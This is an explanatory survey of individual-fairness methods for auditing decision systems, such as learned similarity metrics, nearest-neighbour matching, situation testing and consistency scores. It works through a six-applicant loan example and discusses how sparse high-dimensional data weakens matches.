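If j and k are equally far from i, the probability that an expert judges j to be more similar to i is one half, and it approaches 1 as k moves further away. Suppose an expert has to say whether A is more similar to D or to B. With the original loan distances of 0.02 to D and 0.27 to B, the model predicts that the expert will pick D only 52% of the time. If every distance were ten times as large, the model would predict D more than 99.9% of the time.

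The method therefore infers the scale of the metric from how consistently experts answer. But this consistency does not show how large a difference in outcomes the experts would accept. Evaluators need to ask about that separately, as in *Elicited Adaptation*, where 60 respondents each judged score gaps for 200 pairs of defendants.

The learning procedure has three steps.

1. **Estimate the distances.** For each person i, the algorithm collects the answers that compare two other people with i. It builds a random walk that tends to move towards whoever the experts judged to be further from i. The logarithm of the share of time that the walk spends at each person estimates that person's squared distance from i, apart from a constant.
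2. **Find a starting table.** The algorithm removes the constants and uses eigenvectors, which here pick out the main directions in which people differ, to find a table K that roughly reproduces the estimated distances. This is the spectral start.
3. **Improve the table.** Gradient descent repeatedly makes a small change to K that raises the probability of the answers that the experts actually gave.

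Gradient descent is not guaranteed to converge quickly from an arbitrary starting point. Olson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the spectral starting point is close enough for quick convergence. With n people, the error in K after T rounds is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n.

Their experiments used artificial data and real records on subjects such as employment, diabetes and credit card default. For each dataset, the researchers generated a random "true" metric with three underlying combinations of features. They used simulated answers that followed the Bradley-Terry model instead of asking human experts. They then trained a neural network to be fair under the estimated metric and checked whether it was also fair under the true one.

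One study compared two similarity metrics by measuring how much a model's error grew when an algorithm moved a record a short distance to a point where the model did worse. In the five main experiments, the results under the two metrics differed by less than 1%.

The estimated metric was less reliable for the worst pairs. For the credit card data, the largest ratio of outcome difference to distance was 2.47 under the estimated metric and 0.95 under the true one. The Lipschitz condition allows a ratio of at most 1, so an evaluator using the estimate would have failed a model that complied. In one artificial dataset, the estimate was instead too low, giving a largest ratio of 13.6 when the true metric gave 26.1. Olson and colleagues explain that the largest ratio is unstable, partly because a small error in a very short distance changes it a great deal. Very close pairs are also the ones that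 evaluators most want to check.

The number of answers is also a problem. The artificial experiments used 120 people and 20 features, and drew on about half of the 842,520 possible triplet questions about those people. If each respondent gave 200 answers, collecting 400,000 would take 2,000 respondents. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover a metric from plentiful answers that fit the model, but they don't show whether real experts answer as if they had a single metric in mind.

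### Fairness graphs and partial information

Lahoti and colleagues use judgments about who is equally deserving instead of numerical distances. They record these judgments in a fairness graph, a network that links pairs of people who should receive similar treatment. The links can come from yes-or-no answers about pairs, or from ratings that sort people into classes.

When judges cannot easily compare members of different groups, Lahoti and colleagues rank each group separately and link people at the same relative position. In the loan example, ranking the women and the men by income would link C with D, A with E, and B with F. A's counterpart would then be E, who earns 15,000 more, instead of D. This makes sense if unequal opportunities explain the difference between the groups' incomes. Someone who thinks income means the same thing for everyone would reject the links.

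The method then computes new features for each person, chosen to keep people close if they are linked in the graph or were close neighbours in the original data. The balance between these two aims is adjustable. The method uses the graph only during training, so it can process new applicants without new judgments.

Lahoti and colleagues tested how many labels the method needs by measuring consistency, the share of linked pairs that received the same prediction.

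| Data | Labels used | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial university admissions | 0.17% of possible pairs | 90% |
| US communities | 10% of training communities | 59% |
| US communities | All available labels | 68% |

In the admissions data, labels for about 600 of the 360,000 possible pairs (0.17%) were enough to come close to the best achievable result. The community data needed labels for 30% to 40% of the training communities to come close. But no one in these experiments compared two individuals. The labels for pairs of students came from a computer model, and the community labels came from residents' ratings of their own neighbourhoods. A third experiment, on criminal defendants, used risk rankings from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The results therefore show that the method can spread a few labels across a dataset if the labels are reliable.

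*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) starts with even less information, between 20 and 50 pairs known to be similar. The method works on networks, such as researchers linked by joint papers. It first trains a model to treat the two people in each known pair alike. A second model then predicts which other pairs are similar, and the process repeats 15 times. Each round adds ten pairs. Two of them are chosen at random, because the second model otherwise tends to select pairs from among people it already has information about.

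The researchers scored each method on a weighted average of the accuracy it kept (70%) and the unfairness it removed (30%). FairExpand scored best on five of six networks. On the co-author network, it reduced a measure of unequal treatment of similar people from about 32,600 to 2,800, while an accuracy measure fell from 0.92 to 0.78. Lahoti and colleagues' method reduced the unfairness further, to about 21, but its accuracy was only 0.46. That method is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it does not use the links in the network.

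As in the triplet experiments, a computer supplied the true similarities, here by comparing each pair's features. Guessed pairs may also be more useful for training a system than for testing one. A few wrong guesses during training may reduce accuracy somewhat, but an evaluator who accuses a lender of treating two similar applicants differently needs better evidence that they are similar than a model's guess or a random draw.

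### Whether people can compare pairs

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*, collected human judgments about reoffending cases and tried to learn people's metrics from them. They assumed that the judgments encode a metric, but a study of child welfare gives some reason to doubt that such judgments encode a single metric.

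Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed eight social work students and four parents. They showed them pairs of artificial cases modelled on records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. For each of 14 pairs, the participants said whether the two cases should have the same priority and, if not, which should come first.

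A majority of the 12 participants chose the same answer for 11 pairs, but all 12 agreed on only one, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. Most gave equal priority to cases that differed only in the child's gender, the family's race or the alleged perpetrator's gender. When only the child's age differed, six put the younger child first and five treated the cases equally. Some thought a younger child was less able to report abuse, while others thought age alone should make no difference.

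These answers suggest people can agree that a sensitive attribute should add nothing to the distance between two people. They agree less about how much weight other features should get. A metric needs those weights to compare real people, who rarely differ in only one respect.

The participants also struggled with complicated comparisons. One said it would be easier if only one thing changed at a time. Some imagined a story behind each case to fill in missing facts, and others simply counted the differences in favour of each side. Some called a decision unfair because they thought the system had misjudged one child, without comparing that child with anyone. The researchers had already left out most of the county's more than 100 attributes to make the task manageable.

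Twelve people cannot represent everyone with a stake in child welfare, and the study included no parents with experience of the county's system. A larger sample would still not remove disagreements about values, which Cheng and colleagues suggest settling by a voting rule or by discussion. They also let participants set their own weights in a Euclidean distance and see which cases counted as similar. This could help people notice when their weights conflict with their judgments.

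Larger studies do not necessarily provide distances between people in different groups either. For *Elicited Adaptation*, ten annotators judged 500 pairs from each of two communities of defendants, one Black and one white. Because each pair came from a single community, the judgments do not directly measure how similar a Black defendant is to a white one.

### Bias in the metric

A metric learned from biased judgments can hide the bias it should reveal. Suppose A once took a career break to care for a child, and the experts who answer the triplet questions regard career breaks as a sign of unreliability. The learned metric might then put A and D 0.12 apart instead of 0.02. The 0.10 difference in their chances of approval would be within the allowed limit, and the evaluator would report no problem. This can happen even if the metric doesn't use sex as an input, because career breaks are more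 common among women and act as a proxy.

More answers would not help if the experts share a prejudice. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that mistakes are random and therefore cancel out as answers accumulate. A shared prejudice would remain, and the algorithm would learn it more precisely, as if it were part of the true metric.

Biased features cause the same problem even without human judges. In *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, Cerbone (2021) imagines a delivery robot that avoids neighbourhoods with a history of heavy policing. If the evaluator counts people as similar when they live in the same area, the robot can treat similar people alike and still avoid those neighbourhoods.

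Lahoti and colleagues considered it virtually impossible for people to compare Black defendants with others without importing historical bias, so they ranked the groups separately. Separate rankings prevent prejudice against a whole group from affecting the links, but they assume that people at the same rank are equally deserving whatever their actual risk. They also leave in place any bias within a group's ranking. The community ratings may instead have been biased in favour of Black communities, since residents tend to think well of their own neighbourhoods.

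Publishing the metric, as Dwork and colleagues recommend, gives critics something specific to challenge, though it does not make the metric unbiased. A published weight for career breaks is much easier to dispute than an unstated impression that A is a worse risk. Evaluators can also repeat the test with several defensible metrics. The pair A and D fails under the original loan formula but passes when the formula includes loan size, so the lender would have to explain why asking for a smaller loan should count against A.

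## Finding similar people in a dataset

Once evaluators have a similarity metric, they can search existing records for people to compare. The simplest method is nearest-neighbour matching. To check a lender for discrimination against women, an evaluator would

1. choose a woman from the records,
2. calculate her distance from every man and pick the nearest one,
3. subtract her score from his, and
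4. repeat this for every woman and average the differences.

As a formula,

average gap = (1/n) Σ (s(m(i)) − s(i)), summed over all n women i,

where s is a person's score and m(i) is the man nearest to woman i. Under the original loan formula, which ignores loan size, the search gives these matches.

| Woman | Nearest man | Match distance | His score minus hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | 0.02 | 0.10 |
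| B | E | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| C | D | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The average gap is 0.48/3 = 0.16, well below the 0.28 gap between the two groups' average scores. It is smaller mainly because F, the man with the highest score, is not the nearest man to any of the women, so the comparison excludes him.

The average gap does not measure how badly a system breaks the Lipschitz condition. C contributes 0.35 of the 0.48 total, although C and D are 0.37 apart and so satisfy the condition. Only the pair A and D breaks it, and that pair contributes 0.10.

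### One neighbour or several

An evaluator can compare each woman with the average of her k nearest men instead of with a single man. This matters most when the data contain only decisions, not scores, because a single neighbour gives only a yes or a no, while ten neighbours give an approval rate. A larger k also makes the result depend less on any one man, who may have received an unusual decision for reasons that the data don't record.

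Raising k adds neighbours who are further away, which gradually turns a comparison between similar people into a comparison between groups. With k = 2, the average gap for the six applicants rises slightly to 0.17, and B's result changes sign, from 0.03 below E's score to 0.01 above the average for D and E. With k = 3, each woman is compared with all the men, and the average gap is 0.28, the same as the gap in group averages.

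### Using a match once or several times

D is the nearest man to both A and C. Matching both women to him keeps the match distances as short as possible, but it gives D more influence than the other men have. If his score were 0.10 higher, the average gap would rise by 0.067, twice as much as if he appeared in only one pair.

An evaluator can avoid this by using each man only once. If the evaluator matches A with D and B with E, only F is left for C, at a distance of 1.00. The three gaps are then 0.10, 0.03 and 0.72, which average 0.28.

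This is the gap in group averages again. As in the earthmover argument, the average gap is the same for every one-to-one pairing of two equal-sized groups. If the evaluator had started with C and matched her with D, the match distances would add up to 1.40 instead of 1.10, but the average gap would still be 0.28. The metric has no effect on this average, so finding similar people is useful only if the evaluator also looks at the individual pairs.

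Matching without reuse becomes informative when the other group is larger, because the evaluator can leave some of its members out. Suppose the lender had a fourth male applicant, with an income of 31,000, one year of credit history and a score of 0.22. C would match him at a distance of 0.01, and F would have no partner. The average gap would fall to 0.05, while the gap in group averages would be 0.16. In larger datasets, the order in which the evaluator matches the women can affect who is left out. Choosing the set of pairs with the smallest total distance avoids this but takes more computation.

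### Starting from women, men or both

The evaluator could also start with each man and look for the nearest woman. D's match is A and E's match is B, as before, but F's nearest woman is B, at a distance of 0.68. The gaps are 0.10, 0.03 and 0.32, so the average is 0.15. The average over all six searches is 0.155.

These results are close only by chance, because the two searches measure different things. Starting from the women estimates how much better similar men do, while starting from the men estimates how much worse similar women do. Suppose a lender scores women 0.30 lower than similar men, but only among low earners, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are low earners. With perfect matches, a search from the women would give an average gap of 0.24, and a search from the men would give 0.06. The first figure is more relevant to complaints by women, since it describes the applicants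 who may have been discriminated against. Combining both searches describes the whole pool of applicants, but the result depends on how many women and men are in the pool.

### Situation testing

Lawyers and campaigners compared matched people before computer scientists began searching datasets for such matches. According to *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015), European directives define direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably "than another is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". Proving it therefore requires comparing the complainant with another person, although the words "would be" allow that person to be hypothetical.

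Situation testing produces this evidence by experiment. *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2016) describes how investigators choose pairs of testers who are alike in everything that might affect a decision except a trait such as race. Both testers then try to rent the same flat or apply for the same job, and the investigators record what happens. The method is expensive, and investigators cannot control some factors, such as who else applies.

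Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, adapted the idea to records of past decisions. For each woman whom the lender refused, the method finds the k most similar women and the k most similar men, and compares how often the lender refused each set:

δ = (refusals among the k nearest women)/k − (refusals among the k nearest men)/k.

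The woman herself is not one of the k women. If δ reaches a chosen threshold, the method labels her as a victim of discrimination. A developer can then reverse the decisions in the labelled records before training a new system on the data. A lower threshold removes more of the discrimination but changes more of the data, which can make the new system less accurate.

Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score above 0.50, so that it refuses only A and C.

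| Refused applicant | k | Nearest women refused | Nearest men refused | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 of 1 (B) | 0 of 1 (D) | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 of 2 (B, C) | 0 of 2 (D, E) | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 of 1 (A) | 0 of 1 (D) | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 of 2 (A, B) | 0 of 2 (D, E) | 0.5 |

With k = 1, the method finds no discrimination against A, even though the lender approved D, who is almost identical. It gives the highest possible score to C, who has no close match among the men. This happens because the formula compares a woman's neighbours with each other and leaves out her own refusal.

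If a lender refuses one woman but approves similar women and similar men, her refusal looks more like an isolated mistake than like discrimination against women. But this inference depends on how similar the matches are. A's closest match among the women, B, earns 12,000 more and has three more years of credit history, so B's approval shows little about how the lender treats women like A.

Pappadà and Pauli (2022), in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*, instead compare the woman's outcome with the approval rate of matching men. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, so if D is the match, A's result is 0 − 1 = −1, the worst possible. They find matches by coarsened exact matching, which sorts numbers into bands and matches people only if they are in the same band for every feature. With income bands of 10,000 and credit history bands of five years, A still matches D, but B no longer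 matches E because credit histories of nine and ten years fall in different bands.

Standard coarsened exact matching discards people without a match. Pappadà and Pauli keep them by adding the features one at a time and using the last comparison that still found a match. They repeat this with the features in different random orders and average the results. C doesn't share a band with any man on either feature, so her result would depend on the approval rate for all men.

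To test their measure, Pappadà and Pauli added artificial discrimination to real data by changing up to 10% of the outcomes in each group. On US income data, their measure detected the change more clearly than situation testing with k = 32. They suggest that situation testing may be less sensitive because its k is fixed, while their measure can use very small sets of matching people. Small sets produce more extreme results by chance, so some of the extra sensitivity may come with more false alarms.

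Qureshi and colleagues take the k people nearest to the woman, whatever their group, and compare the refusal rates of the women and men among them. Using a single neighbourhood avoids comparing close women with distant men, but the neighbourhood may contain no men. In that case they substitute a rate from the whole dataset, so the comparison is no longer limited to similar people. They also allow a caliper, the largest match distance that an evaluator accepts.

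### The consistency score

Another common measure ignores the groups altogether. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced the consistency score to check whether a system treats each person like that person's nearest neighbours. In its usual form, the score is

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σ ŷⱼ|.

Here ŷᵢ is the decision about person i, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the inner sum covers i's k nearest neighbours. A score of 1 means everyone received the same decision as all their neighbours. The formula printed in the original paper adds up the neighbours' decisions without averaging them, so with five neighbours a system that approved everyone would score only 0.2. Later versions correct this, including those in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) and in AIF360, an open-source fairness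 toolkit that uses five neighbours by default.

With k = 2 and the cut-off at 0.50, the six loan applicants have a consistency of 0.67. The lender refused A but approved both of A's nearest neighbours, D and B. C and D each received the same decision as one of their two neighbours, and the other three applicants received the same decision as both.

The consistency score doesn't use sex or race, so it can be calculated even when a lender has not recorded them. But it can miss discrimination completely if people's nearest neighbours all belong to their own group. Suppose ten women earn between 40,000 and 40,900, in steps of 100, and ten men earn between 42,000 and 42,900, also in steps of 100. All 20 have six years of credit history, and the lender refuses every woman and approves every man. Two people of the same sex are at most 0.009 apart, while a woman and a man are at least 0.011 apart.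 Everyone's five nearest neighbours are therefore of the same sex and received the same decision. This makes the consistency score a perfect 1, although no woman is more than 0.029 from any man. Situation testing searches each group separately, so it gives every woman the highest possible δ, which is also 1.

A check of group averages would detect this lender's bias, but not after a small addition to the example. Suppose 20 more applicants each earn 40,000 more than someone in the first set, and the lender approves the women among them and refuses the men. Half of the women and half of the men now receive loans, so statistical parity holds, and consistency is still 1. Even the average gap from nearest-neighbour matching is 0, because the men's advantage among low earners cancels the women's advantage among high earners. An evaluator would need to examine each matched pair, or at least average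 the gaps separately at different incomes.

Real groups are rarely this separate on income alone, but proxies for group membership can separate them further. If the metric includes postcode and people of different races live in different areas, most people's nearest neighbours in the dataset will be of their own race.

Consistency can also hide discrimination when the groups are mixed together. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority and are scattered at random among the others, and the lender refuses all 30 and approves everyone else. Each minority applicant gets a different decision from about 97% of their neighbours, while each majority applicant gets a different decision from only about 3%. Averaged over all applicants, the share of neighbours with a different decision is about 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 0.06, so consistency is about 0.94 even though the lender refuses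 the entire minority.

### Consistency for each person

Waller and colleagues proposed more detailed measures in 2025, which *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* describes and applies. They score each person's consistency, cᵢ, as the share of that person's k neighbours who received the same decision. They then add two summaries that use a threshold, such as 0.5.

- The *proportional consistency score* is the share of people whose cᵢ is at or above the threshold.
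- *Balanced conditioned consistency* is the average of cᵢ after replacing every value below the threshold with 0.

In the example of the scattered minority, both summaries would still be high, at about 0.97 and 0.94. The individual scores are more useful, because almost everyone below the threshold would belong to the minority, and an evaluator who checked who those people were would see the problem. But the neighbours can still come from any group, so the new measures do not remove the blind spot. For the 20 women and men with similar incomes, every individual score and both summaries equal 1.

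*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* compared these individual scores with its own, which use probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. Training a system to agree more with its neighbourhood averages improved both kinds of score overall. On the COMPAS data, average consistency rose from 0.88 to 0.99. Yet the two methods often ranked individuals very differently, and in many of the COMPAS tests their rankings were almost unrelated. The loan applicants show how this can happen. When each applicant is compared with two neighbours, the decision-based method flags A, whom the lender refused while approving both neighbours. The probability-based method instead flags C and F, whose probabilities differ from their neighbours' averages by about 0.30, compared with 0.125 for A. C and F are also the applicants furthest from everyone else, so there is the most reason for their probabilities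 to differ.

Using a radius instead of a fixed number of neighbours would exclude such distant comparisons. But with a radius of 0.30, C and F have no neighbours, so the method records no inconsistency for them. The paper therefore reports separately how many people had at least one neighbour.

### What a court or regulator would want

A court hearing A's complaint would want to know whom the lender treated better and how similar that person was to A. It could learn both from matching A with D, who has the same credit history and earns only 2,000 more, but not from the lender's overall consistency score of 0.67. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, likewise want measures of unfairness to retain evidence of harm to individuals, partly so that legal systems might be able to use it.

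The court would also need a threshold for how large a difference in treatment counts as discrimination. Qureshi and colleagues leave this threshold to the law or the court, and they treat a result above it as prima facie evidence, meaning that the case deserves further investigation. The evaluator should choose k and the metric before seeing the results. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, situation testing would flag C if k = 1 and nobody if k = 2, so an evaluator who chose k afterwards could support either side.

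A lender could reply that the women and men still differed in something relevant. Qureshi and colleagues give the example of salaries, where women may earn less partly because they work fewer hours. Even among similar employees, the women may tend to work slightly less than the men. Qureshi and colleagues adjust for such differences with propensity scores, which estimate each person's probability of belonging to the group from their other features. They do this because they expect courts to give more weight to causal evidence than to correlations. The adjustment cannot account for anything missing from the records. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, instead use a causal model to estimate what the decision would have been if the complainant had belonged to the other group.

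A regulator is more likely to be interested in patterns across many applicants. Qureshi and colleagues calculate a discrimination score for every refused member of a group, then train a regression tree, a model that repeatedly splits people by their features, to predict the score. The splits can show, for example, that high scores are concentrated in one region or type of job, so the regulator knows where to investigate. Ruggieri and Turini argue in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery* that legal scholars and practitioners will accept such methods only after researchers provide case studies, better techniques and an established procedure for the analysis.

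Matching also detects direct discrimination better than it detects neutral rules with unequal effects. Žliobaitė describes a "twin test", in which twins who differ only in gender should receive the same prediction, but says it is not enough on its own. A bank that practises redlining passes the equivalent test for race, because it treats neighbours of different races identically. If the metric includes postcode, the evaluator will mostly compare refused applicants with neighbours whom the bank also refused. Leaving postcode out allows comparisons with people elsewhere, but the evaluator must then be able to argue that where applicants live is irrelevant to whether they should get a loan.

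## How sparse data produce poor matches

Nearest-neighbour matching gives every woman a match, even when the nearest man is not much like her. In the loan example, C's nearest man is D, who earns 12,000 more and has five more years of credit history. Six applicants are too few for close matches, but much larger datasets have the same problem once the similarity metric uses more than a handful of features.

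### Why near matches run out

Suppose that every feature runs from 0 to 1 and that n records lie evenly across all the possible combinations. With two features the records fill a square, and with three they fill a cube. A smaller box with side r takes up a share r^f of the space, where f is the number of features, so it contains n × r^f records on average. That average equals one when

r = n^(−1/f).

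This side is a rough guide to how far an evaluator has to look along each feature to find one other person.

| Features | Side of the box with 1,000 records | Records needed to halve the side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 0.50 | about 1 million |
| 15 | 0.63 | about 33 million |
| 20 | 0.71 | about 1 billion |

With two features, the box covers 3% of the range of each. With 15, it covers 63% of the range of every feature, so the nearest person to someone with a low income may have an above-average income. Halving the box's sides takes 2^f times as much data, where f is the number of features, or 32,768 times as much for 15 features.

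A woman can be matched only with men, so she has fewer candidates than there are records. If half of the 1,000 records belong to men, the side length for 15 features rises from 0.63 to 0.66. The increase is small because the side length barely depends on the amount of data, so collecting more data also helps little.

With many features, the nearest person is hardly nearer than the next few. For n records and f features, the box that holds ten records on average has side (10/n)^(1/f). With two features, it is 3.2 times as wide as the box that holds one record, but with 15 features, it is only 1.17 times as wide. A small error in the data can therefore change who the match is.

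Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, worked out how large such an error must be before it can change a match. A person's neighbours stay the same if the furthest neighbour is nearer than everyone else by more than 4ε, where ε is the largest distance by which any record is wrong. B's nearest man is E, at 0.08, and the next is D, at 0.25, a difference of 0.17. E therefore remains B's match as long as no record is wrong by more than about 0.042, or 4,200 of income. Maity also added small random errors to three real datasets while keeping the model's predictions fixed. The more neighbours changed, the more the fairness scores changed, and the COMPAS data were the least stable.

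### Correlated features

The box calculation is too pessimistic for most real data, because features tend to rise and fall together. If income and credit history always rose in step, the 1,000 applicants would lie about 0.0014 apart along the diagonal of the square, instead of filling the square about 0.03 apart. The data would have two features, but their intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the records vary, would be one. Teaching slides from Northeastern University (2023) give the example of photographs of faces. A photograph may contain 18 million pixels, but fewer than 50 attributes may be enough to describe the face.

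*k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) proves that the accuracy of nearest-neighbour predictions depends on the intrinsic dimension, not on the number of features. *Non-Parametric Inference Adaptive to Intrinsic Dimension* (2019) similarly shows that the distance to a neighbour shrinks according to the formula above, with the intrinsic dimension in place of f. If 15 features had an intrinsic dimension of five, the side of the box for 1,000 records would be about 0.25 instead of 0.63.

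These results are local, so they do not guarantee everyone a close match. People with unusual records have few neighbours, even in large datasets. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* limited how far away a neighbour could be and applied this limit to Adult, a US census dataset with almost 49,000 records. It found that 1.49% of people in the test data had no neighbour within the limit. Correlation can also make matching harder when one of the correlated features is the sensitive attribute. For example, if women and men have very different incomes, men's records may be close to each other but far from women's.

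### How distant matches distort the result

A lender can have good reasons to give different scores to two dissimilar people. If an evaluator matches them anyway, the average gap includes this legitimate difference as if it were unfair. C's match with D accounts for most of the average gap of 0.16, even though the pair satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

These errors may not cancel out over many pairs. The men in the example earn more than the women on average, and each of the three women is matched with a man who earns more than her. A lender that ignored sex and scored people only on income would therefore still appear to favour the men. Poor matches can also hide discrimination if the nearest men are worse applicants than the women.

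In their *MLISP* lecture notes, Morgenshtern and Solomon give an example in which the error comes entirely from distance. They place 100 records at random in a cube that runs from −1 to 1 on each feature, and give each record the value e^(−8r²), where r is its distance from the centre. An analyst uses the record nearest the centre to guess the value there, which is exactly 1. With ten features, the nearest record is more than 0.5 away in over 90% of attempts, so the guess is below 0.14. Repeating the experiment with new records gives similar wrong guesses, and an evaluator could mistake their agreement for accuracy.

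Statisticians have studied the same problem in medicine and economics, where matching estimators measure the effect of a treatment by comparing treated people with similar untreated people. Abadie and Imbens (2006), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, showed that the error of these estimators does not in general fall at the usual rate, in proportion to 1/√n. Viel, Truquet and Yamane (2025), in *Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching*, separate the error into a random part, which does fall at the usual rate, and a bias due to distant matches, which may fall only in proportion to n^(−1/f) if the outcome satisfies a Lipschitz condition.

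With 15 features, 100 times as much data would cut the random error by 90% but might cut the bias by only 26%. A larger study can have a narrower margin of error around a figure that is still wrong. The bias falls faster when outcomes change smoothly with the features. Viel and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions on the data, it then falls in proportion to n^(−2/f), where n is the sample size and f is the number of features, and that matching to a single neighbour reaches the usual n^(−1/2) rate with up to four features. With 15 features, 100 times as much data would still leave more than half of the bias.

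An evaluator can improve the matches by removing irrelevant features from the metric. This is another reason to be wary of a lender that proposes a long list of features.

### Allowing for distance

Another approach is to count only the part of each gap that exceeds the match distance:

average excess = (1/n) Σ max(0, s(m(i)) − s(i) − d(i, m(i))), summed over all n women i.

As before, s is a person's score, m(i) is woman i's match and d is the similarity metric. The measure applies the Lipschitz condition to the matched pairs and counts only differences in the man's favour. A's score gap exceeds the distance by 0.08, and B's and C's do not exceed it, so the average excess is 0.08/3 = 0.027.

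The excess, like the Lipschitz condition, is meaningful only if someone has justified the metric's scale. If the evaluator halved every distance, the average would rise to 0.085, and C would still contribute most of it.

It also resolves doubt in the lender's favor. A woman whose nearest male match is 0.37 away can score up to 0.37 lower than he does with no excess, even if part of that difference is due to her sex. People with unusual records therefore get the least protection. C's excess of 0 means the comparison with D provides no evidence of unfairness, but it does not show that the lender treated C fairly.

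Statisticians usually correct for distance differently. *Augmented match weighted estimators for average treatment effects* (2023) describes an estimator that subtracts an estimate of the bias from the result. An evaluator could apply this idea to the loan data by fitting a straight line to the men's incomes and scores. The line rises by about 0.0078 per 1,000 of income, so a man who earned 12,000 less than D would be expected to score about 0.09 lower. This correction would reduce C's gap from 0.35 to 0.26.

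| Woman | Match distance | Gap | Excess over distance | Gap corrected for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.027 | 0.12 |

The two methods differ mainly on C. The excess subtracts the largest difference the metric allows, while the correction subtracts only the difference estimated from the men's scores. The correction doesn't need a justified scale, but it needs a model of how scores depend on income. The poorest man earns 42,000 and C earns 30,000, so the correction assumes that the line continues below the men's incomes, and a more complicated model would not remove that assumption.

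Evaluators can also give distant pairs less weight. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups* (2025) describes a fairness score with weights based on inverse distance. Weighting the three gaps by 1/distance gives an average of 0.097, most of which comes from A. The closest pairs can dominate such an average, and a pair at distance 0 would have infinite weight.

*Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues, 2024) avoids infinite weights by multiplying each gap by e^(−θd²), where θ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With θ = 10, C's gap would count as 0.09 instead of 0.35, while A's would hardly change. The paper also ignores pairs more than a set distance apart. A caliper does the same in matching, but it leaves out people such as C.

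### How poor matches lowered a fairness score

In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how poor matches affect a fairness test that checks whether a model uses features in the same way for similar people from different groups. For example, a lender's model might give a woman and a man the same score but rely mainly on income for one and on savings for the other.

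1. **Find the pairs.** The evaluator picks 50 people at random from one group and finds each one's nearest neighbour in the other group, then does the same in the opposite direction. This gives 100 pairs. The distance is Euclidean, with standardised features.
2. **Explain the predictions.** A method called SHAP calculates how far each feature pushed a person's prediction up or down. These numbers are feature attributions, and each person has a list of them.
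3. **Compare the two groups' lists.** The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how different two collections are.
4. **Calculate a p-value.** The evaluator shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one.

The MMD starts from a function, the kernel, that gives a similarity near 1 for two almost identical lists and near 0 for two very different ones. Its square is

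MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

If the two groups' lists follow the same pattern, people are as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own, and the result is close to 0. Wang and colleagues use the p-value itself as the fairness score. Higher scores are better, and a score of 0.05 or less means the model is unfair.

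They tested the method on one artificial dataset and eight real ones. For each, they trained a neural network without the sensitive attribute or any feature clearly correlated with it, so they expected the network to be fair. Eight of the nine networks had average scores between 0.943 and 1.000 over ten runs. The network for German credit, a set of 1,000 loans from the 1970s, scored only 0.525.

Wang and colleagues attributed the low score to poor matches. They had trained the network on 800 of the German records and kept 200 for testing, so all 100 pairs came from 200 people. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 31% of the records are labelled "female", which would leave about 62 women in a typical test set. Searching all 1,000 records improved the matches and the score.

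| Records searched | Average match distance | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.772 | 0.525 |
| 1,000 | 2.331 | 0.708 |

Even the better matches were not close. If the distance covers the 15 features that the network used, two random people would be roughly 5.5 apart. A distance of 2.331 is less than half of that, but it equals a difference of 0.6 standard deviations on every feature. Using five times as many records reduced the distance by only 16%. The box formula predicts a 10% reduction for 15 unrelated features and 16% for about nine, so correlation between the features may have helped a little.

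Wang and colleagues then varied the number of records more gradually, using a Dutch census dataset of 60,420 people and a network with nine features. They kept the two groups equal in size. As the number of records grew, the average match distance fell steadily, and the score rose until it levelled off at about 1,200 records. They concluded that evaluators should choose matches from at least 1,000 records, but noted that this minimum may vary with the dataset and its dimensions.

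### Whether 1,000 records are enough

The German result is evidence against a general rule of 1,000 records. Even with all 1,000, the score was 0.708, far below the 0.943 of the next-lowest network. The Dutch result also depends on the number of features. In the box formula, 1,200 records with nine features give a side length of 0.45. Reaching the same length would take about 50 records with five features, but about 136,000 with 15. Correlation between features would change these figures, but no single number of records can suit every metric.

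The size of the smaller group also affects match quality. The Dutch experiment used equal groups, so 1,200 records meant 600 people in each. If a minority makes up 3% of a dataset, 1,000 records contain only 30 of its members, and every majority applicant's match has to come from those 30.

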